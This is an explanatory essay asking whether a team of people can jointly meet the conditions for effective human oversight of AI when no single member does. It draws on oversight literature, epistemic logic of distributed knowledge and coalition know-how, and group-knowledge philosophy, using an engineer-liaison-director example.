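# Can a Team Meet the Conditions for Overseeing AI When No Single Member Does?

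## What does it take to oversee an AI system, and what changes with a team?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and intervene when this reduces a risk. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient's scan is overseeing the system, and so is an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can halt them. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require oversight for high-risk uses, in the hope that people will catch what technical safeguards miss. Whether they do depends on what they know and what they are able to do. Researchers from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science have tried to list the exact requirements, mostly for a single overseer. In practice, the person with the authority to stop a system may not understand it, the person who understands it may have no authority, and neither may know much about the place where it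 runs. The question is whether such people can oversee a system effectively together when none of them could do so alone.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence its operations or effects. Overseers can use this authority while the system runs, or afterwards by reversing a faulty decision or adjusting a parameter. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study, still gives the definition in nearly the same words in its background section.

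Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish oversight from mere human presence. Some processes cannot produce an output until a person approves it, which makes that person part of the process. An overseer stands outside a process that runs without them, and can prevent, change or override what it produces. Someone who clicks "approve" all day without exercising judgement is part of the process and does not oversee it.

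### Four conditions for one person

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they derive their conditions from what it takes for a person to do that reliably. Some available action must avert the risk. The person must know that the risk exists and which action would help, be able to carry out that action, and want to do so.

Causal power is the ability to really affect the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applications may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the provider. The condition isn't met if the stop button is broken, even if the person pressing it is alert and well-meaning. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", and say the same of a workplace that ignores the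 overseer's actions by default.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about one's decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would lead to. This knowledge can include social or cultural norms, and it need not be perfect. For example, a judge might see a defendant's high recidivism score before thinking about the case. The score acts as an anchor, so the judge mainly notices evidence that agrees with it. The judge has the power to set the score aside but lacks the epistemic access to see why they should.

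Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow it through. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a job overseeing autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Severe lack of sleep or a seizure also undermines self-control. This condition seldom fails alone, since someone whose mind wanders soon loses track of the situation too. It is still a separate condition, because a person can have full self-control and lack both knowledge and a way to intervene.

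An overseer has fitting intentions if they mean to reduce risks and, in doing so, give suitable weight to the interests of users and others. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could fully meet the other three conditions and use them to mark down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

An oversight person is effective, on this account, if and only if all four conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues deliberately use loose words like "sufficient" and "fitting" because a factory and an admissions office need each condition met to a different degree. Effectiveness also comes in degrees. Calling someone effective means that they are effective enough for their setting, and how much is enough remains an open question.

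Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also, according to Sterz and colleagues, what it takes to be morally responsible for something. Hence their formula:

Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions

The racist overseer is fully responsible for the outcome but no use as a safeguard, which shows that an overseer can be responsible without being effective. The person with the broken stop button is neither, and it would be unfair to blame them for the accident. So when an employer deprives an overseer of any one of the first three conditions, the risk remains and the overseer can't fairly be held responsible for it.

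Some experimental evidence suggests that people feel this link. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone go through ten critical situations. The screen showed six possible actions each time, of which participants could select six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. The software greyed out unsafe actions, so a correct choice normally remained, but the last situation ended in a crash whatever anyone chose. Participants with a single selectable action made better decisions than the rest, but they felt less responsible for the crash, less like its cause and less knowledgeable. The sense of responsibility did not differ detectably between the groups with two, four and six actions. Feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible, and these were laypeople with nothing real at stake. Still, the result fits the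 formula rather well, since the sense of responsibility was lower when participants had no real alternative.

All four conditions have the same grammatical subject. Sterz and colleagues write throughout of "the oversight person", and it is this one person who must have the power, the knowledge, the self-control and the intentions. A little notation makes the restriction visible. Let C(x), E(x), S(x) and F(x) say that person x has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A group contains an effective overseer only if

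∃x [C(x) ∧ E(x) ∧ S(x) ∧ F(x)],

that is, if some single member has all four. A weaker requirement would be

∃x C(x) ∧ ∃x E(x) ∧ ∃x S(x) ∧ ∃x F(x),

where each condition has an owner but the owners may differ. Any group that passes the strict test passes the weak one. The reverse does not hold: a powerful member who knows nothing and a knowledgeable member who can do nothing will pass only the weak test.

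Sterz and colleagues allow for more than one responsible person. If an overseer and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) each have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to the same risk, they share responsibility for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that when the person who deploys an AI agent and the company that built it must both answer for a harm, each answers for all of it.

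When a team meets the conditions only jointly, no single member meets all of them. A second overseer who meets every condition gives an organisation a backup, but the 2024 definition has no term for two people who meet the conditions only together. Sterz and colleagues say that they left out group responsibility for simplicity and that others could adapt the definition to include it, but they do not work out how.

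The closest successors still assume that a single person does the overseeing. Baum and Laux define an overseer as a human who is systematically prepared and "in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene". Baum and colleagues describe one "principal" who sets the rules for an AI agent in advance and revises them after inspecting what it did. They state that their account would need further work to cover several people who share oversight, or a principal that is an institution. In their view, the control arrangements could accommodate several principals easily enough, but the analysis of responsibility would be harder to extend. That may be too optimistic about control, since a control arrangement also has to get the relevant knowledge to whoever acts.

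### Oversight spread over layers and roles

There are still good reasons to involve several people. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) observes that the understanding a system requires can exceed any individual's capacity or available time. Experts who complement one another each have less to learn, but they depend on one another, so the paper proposes testing a handover before anyone relies on it, by having the receiving group find and combine the relevant expertise. Involving several people can also provide independence. Baum and Laux point out that the only plausible front-line overseer is sometimes the person who already works inside the process, and that someone at another level can then supply the critical distance. Overseers also seem to want colleagues. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), four groups of three checked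 an AI system's grading of student tests, and the participants asked for clear roles and for exchange with other overseers.

In the summer of 2025, researchers from these fields spent a week on the subject at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports that the participants kept the four conditions and also held that oversight can work across "distributed roles within human oversight teams". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the full framework. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight often takes place within distributed structures, and "one or more people" monitor the system and intervene. An operator might watch single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline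 cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. A compliance officer might check whether the operators and developers are talking to each other.

The two papers also measure effectiveness differently. Sterz and colleagues treat it as a property of a person, while Gaube and colleagues assess it by how far oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A team that lowers harm is effective by the second measure, regardless of which member knew what, but it could fail the 2024 definition from Sterz and colleagues because no single member meets all four conditions.

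The framework has at least three layers of oversight, which a hospital can illustrate:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns. A system designer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance, and eventually retrains the model.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order a retraining.

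People in every layer go through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The layers consist of roles, so one person can work in several of them.

Gaube and colleagues then list what monitoring and intervening require. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant cues are available in time and the overseers detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervening requires a feasible intervention, meaning one that exists, fits the situation and has acceptable drawbacks. It also requires capable people, which includes their authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and, where several people divide the work, coordination. Most of these requirements correspond to the 2024 conditions. Monitoring supports epistemic access, authority and feasibility belong to causal power, and willingness is close to fitting intentions. Coordination is new, because a lone overseer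 has nobody to coordinate with.

Layered oversight departs less from the single overseer than it seems if the people in each layer complete their own loop. The radiologist can be a complete overseer of single reports and the system designer a complete overseer of the model, and the 2024 definition fits both. But Gaube and colleagues also describe escalation, in which an overseer who finds a risk they cannot reduce passes it to another layer. One person then monitors and another intervenes, and the paper says little about what information the first must give the second. It even describes the capacity to intervene in the singular, as depending on "the overseer having both the understanding" to see that action is needed and the control to take it. Gaube and colleagues do recognize that dividing the work has its own dangers, and they note in their hiring example that responsibility might diffuse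 between two overseers.

### An engineer, a liaison and a director

Suppose an organisation runs an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An engineer reads its logs and sees that it is writing to a certain database (fact p). A liaison to the department that owns the database knows that the database is live, not a test copy (fact q). A director can pause the agent but knows neither fact.

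Pausing is right only if p and q both hold. If the agent is writing to a test copy, a pause interrupts useful work without preventing any damage, and if the database is live but the agent is not touching it, there is nothing to stop. Suppose both hold, and all three people are awake, free to act and keen to prevent damage.

| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
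|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | No, cannot pause the agent | No, knows p but not q | Yes | Yes |
| Liaison | No, cannot pause the agent | No, knows q but not p | Yes | Yes |
| Director | Yes | No, knows neither | Yes | Yes |

No row has a yes for every condition, so none of the three members is an effective overseer. The epistemic access column has no yes at all, so the team fails even the weak test, which requires only that some member meets each condition. If the engineer had known both facts, one member would have had the knowledge and another the power, and the team would only have needed to connect them. But the knowledge is split among the members, so the team can jointly meet the conditions only if a team can have epistemic access in some sense that doesn't require any member to have it.

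The entries under causal power are open to dispute, because the engineer can write to the director. If the director always pauses the agent when the engineer asks, the engineer arguably has causal power, much as the admissions overseer may need only to disregard a ranking and report the fault. But if nobody reads the message, writing to the director is a pseudo-option. So a member's power depends partly on how the others respond, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

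The engineer and the liaison could each tell the director what they know. The director would then meet all four conditions, the 2024 definition would apply as it stands, and the team would only have served to inform one person. This works when the facts are as simple as p and q. But real evidence can take years of training to read, or there may be too much of it and too little time, and then the director receives only a request to pause. A director who acts on that request arguably has sufficient knowledge, since Sterz and colleagues ask only that an overseer know enough to achieve their objectives, and "my reliable colleagues say that we must pause" may be enough. But a director who pauses on any confident request cannot tell a sound warning from a mistaken one, and is much like the gate that approves everything. Much of the disagreement about team oversight is about whether such a director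 knows enough.

The example may also involve a responsibility gap, a harm for which no individual meets the conditions of responsibility. If nobody pauses the agent and it corrupts the records, each of the three lacked something they would need to be responsible for the failure to pause it. They may still be responsible for smaller failings, the engineer perhaps for not sharing p, but it is far from clear that these add up to responsibility for the corrupted records.

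The example raises three questions, and they need not have the same answer:

- Can a team meet the conditions jointly, even in principle? This depends on what it means for a group to know something, to be able to do something and to be responsible for it.
- Do real teams manage it? The engineer and the liaison could save the database with two short messages, and whether people in their position send them is a matter for experiments and accident records.
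- Should the rules accept it? A regulator could believe that teams often succeed and still insist on one fully qualified person, because that person's training and authority are easier to inspect than the messages between three people.

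## Can a team know what none of its members knows?

The engineer knows that the agent is writing to the database (p) and the liaison knows that the database is live (q), but none of the three colleagues knows "p and q". Yet people often say that a company knew its product was dangerous, or that a crew knows where its ship is, without having any one person in mind. Perhaps the three colleagues know "p and q" in a similar sense. Logicians have defined several senses in which a group can know something.

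### Four possible situations

The facts p and q can each be true or false, so there are four possible situations. In the logicians' model, a person knows something if it is true in every situation they cannot rule out. The engineer has read the logs and can rule out both situations in which p is false. p is true in both remaining situations, but q is true in only one, so the engineer knows p but not q.

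| Situation | Can the engineer rule it out? | Can the liaison? | Can the director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p true, q true (the actual situation) | No | No | No |
| p true, q false | No | Yes | No |
| p false, q true | Yes | No | No |
| p false, q false | Yes | Yes | No |

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give several meanings to the claim that a group knows something. Their subject is networks of computers, but the definitions apply equally well to people. Someone in the group may know it, or everyone may. The group has distributed knowledge of it if a person who knew everything that each member knows would know it too. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, put this in terms of situations: a group cannot tell two situations apart if none of its members can. The group can therefore rule out whatever at least one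 member can rule out. What remains is the overlap of the members' lists of open situations:

{pq, p¬q} ∩ {pq, ¬pq} ∩ {pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q} = {pq}.

Only the actual situation is on all three lists, and "p and q" is true in it. So the team has distributed knowledge of "p and q", although each member's list includes a situation in which it is false. The director's list contains all four situations, so the engineer and the liaison would have the same distributed knowledge without the director. If the liaison left, the team could no longer rule out the situation in which the database is only a test copy.

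Common knowledge is much stronger. It requires that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show what this adds with an old puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both children already knew that someone was muddy, but Alice couldn't be sure that Bob knew, because if she were clean, he would see no mud. After the announcement, if Bob saw no mud, he would answer "yes" at once. When he doesn't, Alice can work out that she is muddy. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

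These kinds of knowledge can be ranked by strength. Common knowledge implies that everyone knows, which implies that someone knows, which implies distributed knowledge. The three colleagues have only distributed knowledge, but a single message from the engineer to the liaison would move them up to the next level, because the liaison would then know both facts. Halpern and Moses call this kind of step "fact discovery". Their example is a deadlock, in which computers wait for one another and none can proceed. The deadlock is distributed knowledge in the network before any one machine knows about it, and a detection algorithm has to combine what the separate machines know.

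Common knowledge, the strongest form of group knowledge, is harder to attain. Halpern and Moses prove that a group cannot attain it by sending messages that might fail to arrive, and *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) revises the definition for settings in which the traditional kind does not arise. Common knowledge is important when several people have to act at once, but a director who can pause the agent without anyone else's help doesn't need it.

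Distributed knowledge, on the other hand, requires very little. Three strangers on different continents would have distributed knowledge of "p and q" if they happened to hold the same information as the engineer, the liaison and the director, even if they had never met and had no way of meeting. Distributed knowledge is what a group could learn by pooling its information, and whether the group already knows it is a separate question.

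### Groups that know more than their members

Some philosophers think that a group can know something that no member knows, if it is organised in the right way. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup, 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Alexander Bird that closely resembles the three-person example. A physicist tries to establish a physical claim, while a mathematician tries to prove that a conjecture follows from it. They don't communicate. An assistant has a finished draft and publishes it if and only if both results arrive. When the paper appears, neither researcher knows that the other has succeeded, so neither knows that the conjecture is true. Kallestrup argues that the team does know it, because the result came from the members' skill and from a plan they had made together. Kallestrup's *Who Knows?* gives a popular version of the case, about parallel universes,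 in which the assistant cannot follow the physics or the mathematics and so doesn't know the result either.

The three strangers would not qualify, because Kallestrup reserves group knowledge for structured groups, whose members have connected roles, a common purpose and rules for pursuing it. The rules can also deprive a group of knowledge. Suppose that every juror has heard from a reliable source that the defendant caused an accident, but the judge tells them to disregard this as hearsay, and the other evidence is too weak to convict. Kallestrup concludes that each juror knows who caused the accident but the jury does not. Jennifer Lackey, the leading critic of such views, objects that the ban on hearsay is a rule of procedure with no bearing on what anyone has reason to believe. Kallestrup replies that a criminal court exists only under its legal rules and has no other way of forming a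 view. An oversight board that may consider only formal reports could likewise fail to know about a fault that every member privately knows about.

Bird goes further than Kallestrup. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2022) sets out his three requirements for a body that can have "social knowledge". The body must regularly produce statements, have procedures that make those statements more likely to be true, and have its statements used in action or further inquiry. Science qualifies, since it has journals, peer review and people who use the results. In Bird's best-known example, quoted in full in Carter's *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat*, Dr N. publishes a discovery in a little-read field. Some years later Dr N. is dead, and all the paper's other readers have died or forgotten it. Then Professor O. finds it through an index and makes it famous.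 Bird holds that the scientific community knew the result all along, even when it was in nobody's mind, because anyone who needed it could have looked it up. In a companion case, a recluse called Dr Q. dies without publishing her results, so the community never knows them.

Kallestrup thinks this goes too far. If the library burned down, the community would lose its supposed knowledge of Dr N.'s result even though no living person had changed. In Kallestrup's view, what a group knows must depend on its members, including what they do and how they are related. The disagreement has practical consequences for oversight. Suppose an old wiki page records that the database is live, but no current employee has read the page. On Bird's account, the organisation might well know that the database is live, but on Kallestrup's it would not know this, though it could find out.

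### Knowledge that nobody can act on

Lackey's main objection rests on two principles about knowledge and action, which Povich states in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. An agent who knows something can rationally act as if it is true, and a group acts only if at least one member does something that contributes to the action. If every member is unaware of something the group supposedly knows, the group can act on it only through people who have no reason to act that way, so it could do the right thing only by luck. The group therefore cannot rationally act on the supposed knowledge, and by the first principle it doesn't have it.

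Hiller and Randall quote Lackey's best example. The 47 members of a UN population commission each enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends the result to the *New York Times*. No member is aware of the finding. If the commission had to vote on more funding for programmes for Latinos, its members would see no evidence that the birth rate was rising and would vote no, so the computer's output would not influence what the commission did.

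The objection is strong against the three colleagues as they are now. If someone asks the director this afternoon whether to pause the agent, the director has no more reason to say yes than on any other day. Pausing would be a lucky guess, even though the team has distributed knowledge of the fact that would justify it.

Defenders of group knowledge have answered in three ways, each supplying a connection that Lackey's example lacks. Kallestrup points out that the physicist and the mathematician do act on what they know by sending their results to the assistant, and that their separate actions add up to the team's action because they planned it that way. Hiller and Randall compare the surprise vote to catching a person off guard with a question whose answer they know but can't recall in time. They suggest that the commission could decide beforehand that its vote will automatically follow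 the data, so its finding would determine its vote. Povich distinguishes acting on knowledge from merely acting in accordance with it. In Povich's variant of Dr N.'s case, one trusted automated system finds the forgotten result and passes it to another, which recommends a drug. A member of the community then clicks "approve" without hearing of the result.

Povich's variant may save the claim that groups can have knowledge, but it does little to show that they can oversee AI. Someone who clicks "approve" on a recommendation without knowing its basis resembles the person Baum and Laux count as part of the process rather than its overseer. The other two answers are better, but they don't yet help the three colleagues, because nobody has arranged for p and q to reach the director.

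In a second example from Lackey, which Carter also discusses, Dr N.'s paper is forgotten, and scientists come to believe the opposite of its finding and approve cancer drugs on that basis. It is hard to maintain that the community knows the finding when its members agree that it is false and act on that belief. Povich replies that the published result could undermine the scientists' belief, rather than the reverse, because the result is true, reliable and easy to find. This seems a fair criticism of the scientists, who should have looked for the result, but it is less convincing as a claim about what they know, and it doesn't help a patient who has taken one of the drugs.

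In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Lackey proposes that a group's belief has enough justification for knowledge only if some members, perhaps a good share of those with decision-making authority, have that justification themselves and their grounds fit together. She imagines 99 prison guards who all believe that an inmate is planning an escape. A third suspect only Alan, a third only Bart and a third only Chris. Because their reasons contradict one another, Lackey denies that the group's belief is justified. In the three-person example, the director has the decision-making authority, so on Lackey's view the team would probably not know that it should pause the agent until the director knew.

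One can also accept that teams achieve what no member could and still doubt that there is a knower besides the members. Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that solving a problem as a group requires only several people who bring about the solution together, not a group agent over and above them. An organisation that wants its AI agent paused in time could take the same view and care more about how p and q reach the director than about who or what knows them.

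### Knowing who knows what

A middle position between distributed knowledge and a fully informed director is that a team knows something if its members know where the pieces are and can fetch them. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s to explain how couples and other close groups remember things. One partner keeps track of the bills and the other of relatives' birthdays, and each knows what to ask the other. The system consists of what each person remembers, their knowledge of who remembers what, and the conversations in which they share information.

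The table of four situations hides how much this matters, because in every row the engineer can tell whether p is true and the liaison can tell whether q is true. The director therefore always knows whom to ask about each. A model of a real director has to include situations the director can't rule out in which the engineer hasn't read the logs, or the liaison has never heard of the database. Adding them doesn't change the team's distributed knowledge of "p and q", since the engineer and the liaison can rule out the added situations about themselves, but the director no longer knows whom to ask.

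Instruments can do some of this work. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes an airliner coming in to land. As it slows down, the crew has to extend the flaps and slats on its wings at certain speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight. The crew looks up the speeds for that weight on a printed card and sets small movable markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of the airspeed dials. The pilots can then compare the needle with the markers instead of keeping the numbers in their heads. Hutchins treats the whole cockpit, including the pilots, card and dials, as the system that remembers.

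Hutchins had also studied navigation on a US Navy ship, the USS Palau. When the ship approached port, a team of eight fixed its position every three minutes (Faulkner, 2022, *Collective and extended knowledge*). Hiller and Randall use the ship as an example against Lackey, arguing that questioning the crew one by one would be a poor test of whether the ship could find its way. They conclude that a group's knowledge depends on whether its whole arrangement, devices included, works properly for the group's purposes.

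The speed bugs store information outside anyone's head, as Dr N.'s paper did, but they give Bird less support than this similarity suggests. They sit on a dial that the pilots are already watching, and both pilots know what they mean, whereas Dr N.'s paper sat on a shelf until someone happened to search for it. Unlike the three colleagues, the crew can also prepare what it needs in advance, because every landing requires the same kinds of speeds. A director with a perfect directory would know whom to ask about the logs and the database, but may have no reason to ask today. Someone has to start the conversation, and experiments can test whether people in teams volunteer what only they know.

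### What to do and when to do it

Sterz and colleagues sum up epistemic access by saying that an overseer "must know what to do and when to do it". To meet this condition as a team, a team must itself know what to do and when to do it.

Distributed knowledge passes half of this test. The team's combined information rules out every situation but one, and in that one, pausing the agent is the right thing to do. But the team could have this distributed knowledge all week while the agent corrupts the records, so it doesn't amount to knowing when to act. Bird's social knowledge has the same weakness. A published result helps only if somebody looks it up, and Professor O. did so years after Dr N. published. A good directory makes the result quicker to find, but somebody still has to see a reason to look for it.

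Kallestrup's research team does better because its assistant acts as soon as both results arrive. The three colleagues could do the same. The engineer would notify the director if p is true, the liaison would notify the director if q is true, and the director would pause the agent once both notices arrive. In the other three situations, at least one notice would be missing and the agent would keep running. The team would therefore do the right thing at the right time in all four situations.

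But now the director arguably knows "p and q" too. If the engineer sends a notice only when p is true and the liaison only when q is true, and the director knows this, then receiving both notices rules out every row of the table but the first, even if the director can't read a log. Similarly, Kallestrup's assistant may know that the conjecture is true on the word of two reliable experts without understanding the proof. If so, the most convincing example of a group that knows more than its members includes a member who knows what the group knows, which is roughly what Lackey requires. Kallestrup could answer that the assistant cannot know a claim without grasping it, but it isn't obvious that the overseer of an AI system needs that much understanding to know what to do and when.

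This depends on how reliable the notices are. If the engineer sometimes sends one by mistake, the director can no longer rule out that p is false. Sterz and colleagues require only sufficient knowledge, so an occasional mistake may be tolerable, especially where an unnecessary pause does little harm and missing a necessary one does a lot.

A more serious limit is that somebody must have worked out in advance that p and q are dangerous together. Otherwise the engineer would see an ordinary database write and have no reason to report it, and the liaison would have no reason to mention that the database is live. A directory of who knows what is more useful than agreed notices against a danger nobody foresaw, because an engineer who finds something odd in the logs can at least ask the liaison what the database is for.

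## Can a team act on knowledge and power that different members hold?

A team can know what to do and still fail to do it, because the person who could act lacks what the others know. Logicians study this problem under the name of coalition know-how, where a coalition is any set of people who might act together. When people say after an accident that a team "could have stopped it", they may mean any of four things:

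- A joint plan existed that would have worked.
- The team had distributed knowledge that such a plan existed.
- The team had distributed knowledge of which plan would work.
- Each member knew their own part in such a plan.

The team has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge. Each claim on the list implies the ones above it, but a team can satisfy one without satisfying the next.

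### Having a plan and knowing which plan it is

Naumov and Tao start with a traveller at a fork in a road. According to a sign, one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but the traveller can't tell which is which. She knows that some plan would get her to prosperity, because one of the two roads must lead there. But she doesn't know how to get there, because she doesn't know which plan would work.

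In their notation, S_C φ means that coalition C has a joint plan that would achieve the goal φ, K_C means that C has distributed knowledge of what follows, and H_C φ means that C knows how to achieve φ. Knowing that a plan exists and knowing which plan works differ only in the order of two phrases:

K_C S_C φ: in every situation that C cannot rule out, some plan achieves φ.

H_C φ: some plan achieves φ in every situation that C cannot rule out.

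K_C S_C φ allows a different plan in each situation, so it holds at the fork, where going left works in one situation and going right works in the other. H_C φ fails there because it requires a single plan that works in every situation, and the traveller has no such plan.

A group can also have a plan that would work without knowing that it has one. *Second-Order Know-How Strategies* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) describes a self-driving truck behind a self-driving car at a junction, where another car is about to run a stop sign. If the truck and the car ahead of it both speed up, nobody crashes. But buildings hide the oncoming car from both vehicles. If the oncoming car were a little closer to the junction, speeding up would cause a crash, and the truck would have to slow down instead. The two vehicles can't tell these situations apart, so they can't know that speeding up would work. A third self-driving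 car can see the danger and could tell them.

Know-how also depends on who is in the group, even among groups with equal power. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, three people, here called Anna, Ben and Carla, vote left or right and the majority decides, so any two of them can control the outcome. Right is the correct vote. Anna and Ben can't rule out a situation in which they should vote left, so they don't know how to succeed even though they have enough votes. Carla can rule that situation out, so she and Ben know how to succeed.

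### Each member's own part

The definition of H_C φ lets a coalition use everything its members know between them, as if they had already talked. Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015) make this assumption explicit in *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*. In their version of the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of two shells. One guesser sees where the ball goes but isn't allowed to choose a shell, and the other can choose but didn't see. Neither can win alone, but Jiang and colleagues count them as able to win together, on the assumption that coalition members share their knowledge before they act.

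Defining ability this way avoids a problem with some rival definitions, under which a group has an ability only if every member has the relevant knowledge, or if it is common knowledge among them. Suppose the guesser who saw the ball may also choose the shell. That guesser can win alone. Under the rival definitions, the guesser loses this ability by teaming up with someone who didn't see the ball, which is absurd if the newcomer does nothing. With distributed knowledge, adding a member never takes an ability away. But the definition assumes that the members have already shared what they know, and a team's success often depends on whether they do.

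The stricter alternative looks at each member separately. A uniform strategy is a plan that has a person do the same thing in all situations they cannot tell apart. The guesser who didn't see the ball can follow "choose the left shell" but cannot follow "choose the shell with the ball". Duijf and Broersen (2016), in *Representing Strategies*, point out that a coalition's uniform strategy is a collection of these strategies, one for each member. Each member must know their own part, but nobody needs to know the whole plan.

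This rules out some teams that have distributed knowledge of the right plan. Suppose you know only what I should do, and I know only what you should do. Together we know the whole plan, yet neither of us can carry out our part. Duijf and Broersen use this case to show that it matters how knowledge of a plan is spread among the members, as well as whether the team has it.

Uniformity is not enough either. A traveller who always goes left is following a uniform strategy, and it succeeds if the left road happens to be the good one, but she didn't know that it would. Duijf and Broersen therefore also require an individual to know that following the strategy achieves the goal. Claim four on the list is about knowing one's part in this fuller sense, because overseers who get it right by luck are a weak safeguard.

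### Two doctors and one patient

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, describe a patient with two illnesses and two doctors who each know how to treat one of them. Call the illnesses a heart problem and a kidney problem. In the simple version of the case, the heart doctor knows that treatment *a* cures the heart problem but not whether it helps the kidneys, and the kidney doctor knows that treatment *b* cures the kidney problem but not whether it helps the heart. The treatments don't affect each other. Treatment *a* leaves only outcomes in which the heart is healthy, and treatment *b* leaves only outcomes in which the kidneys are healthy, so giving both leaves only outcomes in which both are healthy. Neither doctor knows how to cure the patient, but together they could do it without communicating, by each giving the treatment they know.

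In Liu and Wang's harder version of the case, the patient has both a heart problem and a kidney problem. Each doctor is sure of the problem in their own specialty but unsure whether the patient has the other one, and the right treatment for each illness depends on whether the other is present.

The heart doctor can't rule out two situations, {both illnesses, heart problem only}. Treatment *a* cures the heart in the first, but the second calls for a different treatment. No single treatment works in both, so the heart doctor doesn't know how to cure even the heart problem. The kidney doctor is in the same position with {both illnesses, kidney problem only}. Taken together, however, the doctors can rule out everything except

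{both, heart only} ∩ {both, kidney only} = {both},

and in that situation giving *a* and *b* cures the patient. So the pair knows how to cure the patient, in the sense of H_C φ. Neither doctor knows their own part until they compare diagnoses. If they happened to give *a* and *b* without talking, the patient would recover, but only because two guesses came out right.

The two versions differ in whether each doctor has all the information their own treatment requires. Both do in the simple version, but in the harder one each needs a fact that only the other has.

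### When plans take several steps

Liu and Wang allow a group more than simultaneous actions. Two people can move a heavy couch around a corner although neither could do it alone. A mathematician who can prove a lemma and another who can derive a theorem from it know together how to prove the theorem, if they work in that order. Plans of several steps are closer to what overseers do, but they break a rule that holds when everyone acts once at the same time. Logicians call it the cooperation axiom. For two groups C and D with no members in common, it can be written as

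(H_C φ ∧ H_D ψ) → H_{C∪D}(φ ∧ ψ).

If C knows how to achieve φ and D knows how to achieve ψ, then together they know how to achieve both. This is easy to prove in Naumov and Tao's one-step setting. C's actions guarantee φ whatever anyone else does, and D's actions guarantee ψ in the same way. The combined group can rule out every situation that either group could rule out alone, so both guarantees still hold, and φ and ψ are both true after the one step.

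Liu and Wang give two reasons why the axiom fails in their setting. First, the plans may reach their goals after different numbers of steps, so φ may no longer be true by the time ψ is. Second, the actions may be incompatible. For example, one person may know how to open a door and another how to close it, but they can't do both at once. This second problem can arise even in a single step because Liu and Wang, unlike Naumov and Tao, allow for combinations of actions that nobody can carry out.

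Both problems could easily affect a team that oversees an AI agent. Suppose the agent has damaged some records. The engineer knows how to restore yesterday's copy of the database, and the liaison knows how to get the department working with the database again. If the liaison reopens it while the engineer is still restoring the copy, the restoration will wipe out any new records that staff enter. They can avoid this by restoring first and reopening afterwards, but neither person's own plan includes that order, so somebody has to add it. An organisation therefore can't tell what the members can do together from a list of what each can do.

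Plans with several steps also depend on memory. In a variant of Naumov and Tao's fork, the traveller first chooses which of two identical-looking forks to walk to. She knows which road is the good one at each fork. If she forgets on the way which fork she chose, she arrives knowing that a good road exists but not which one it is. A team that changes shifts halfway through an incident may well have the same problem, unless the outgoing shift recorded what it did.

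### Pausing only when both facts hold

The engineer knows that the agent is writing to the database (p), the liaison knows that the database is live (q), and the director can pause the agent. The goal has to be that the director pauses the agent exactly when p and q both hold. If the goal were only to prevent damage, the director could meet it without help from the other two by always pausing the agent, but the organisation would then lose the use of it.

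In the actual situation a plan for this exists, since the director can pause. The team's distributed knowledge rules out every other situation, so the team knows, in the sense of H_C φ, that pausing is the plan that works. But the director can't rule out any of the four situations, so a uniform strategy must have the director do the same thing in all of them. Always pausing is wrong in the three situations where p or q is false, and never pausing is wrong in the one where both are true. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the chance of pausing would have to be 1 in one situation and 0 in the others, and the director can't tell which is which. Without messages, then, no uniform strategy achieves the goal.

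| | A plan exists | The group knows that one exists | The group knows which one works | Each member knows their part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller at the fork | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Truck and car at the junction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two guessers, before they talk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two doctors, simple version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two doctors, harder version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
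| Engineer, liaison and director, before any message | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

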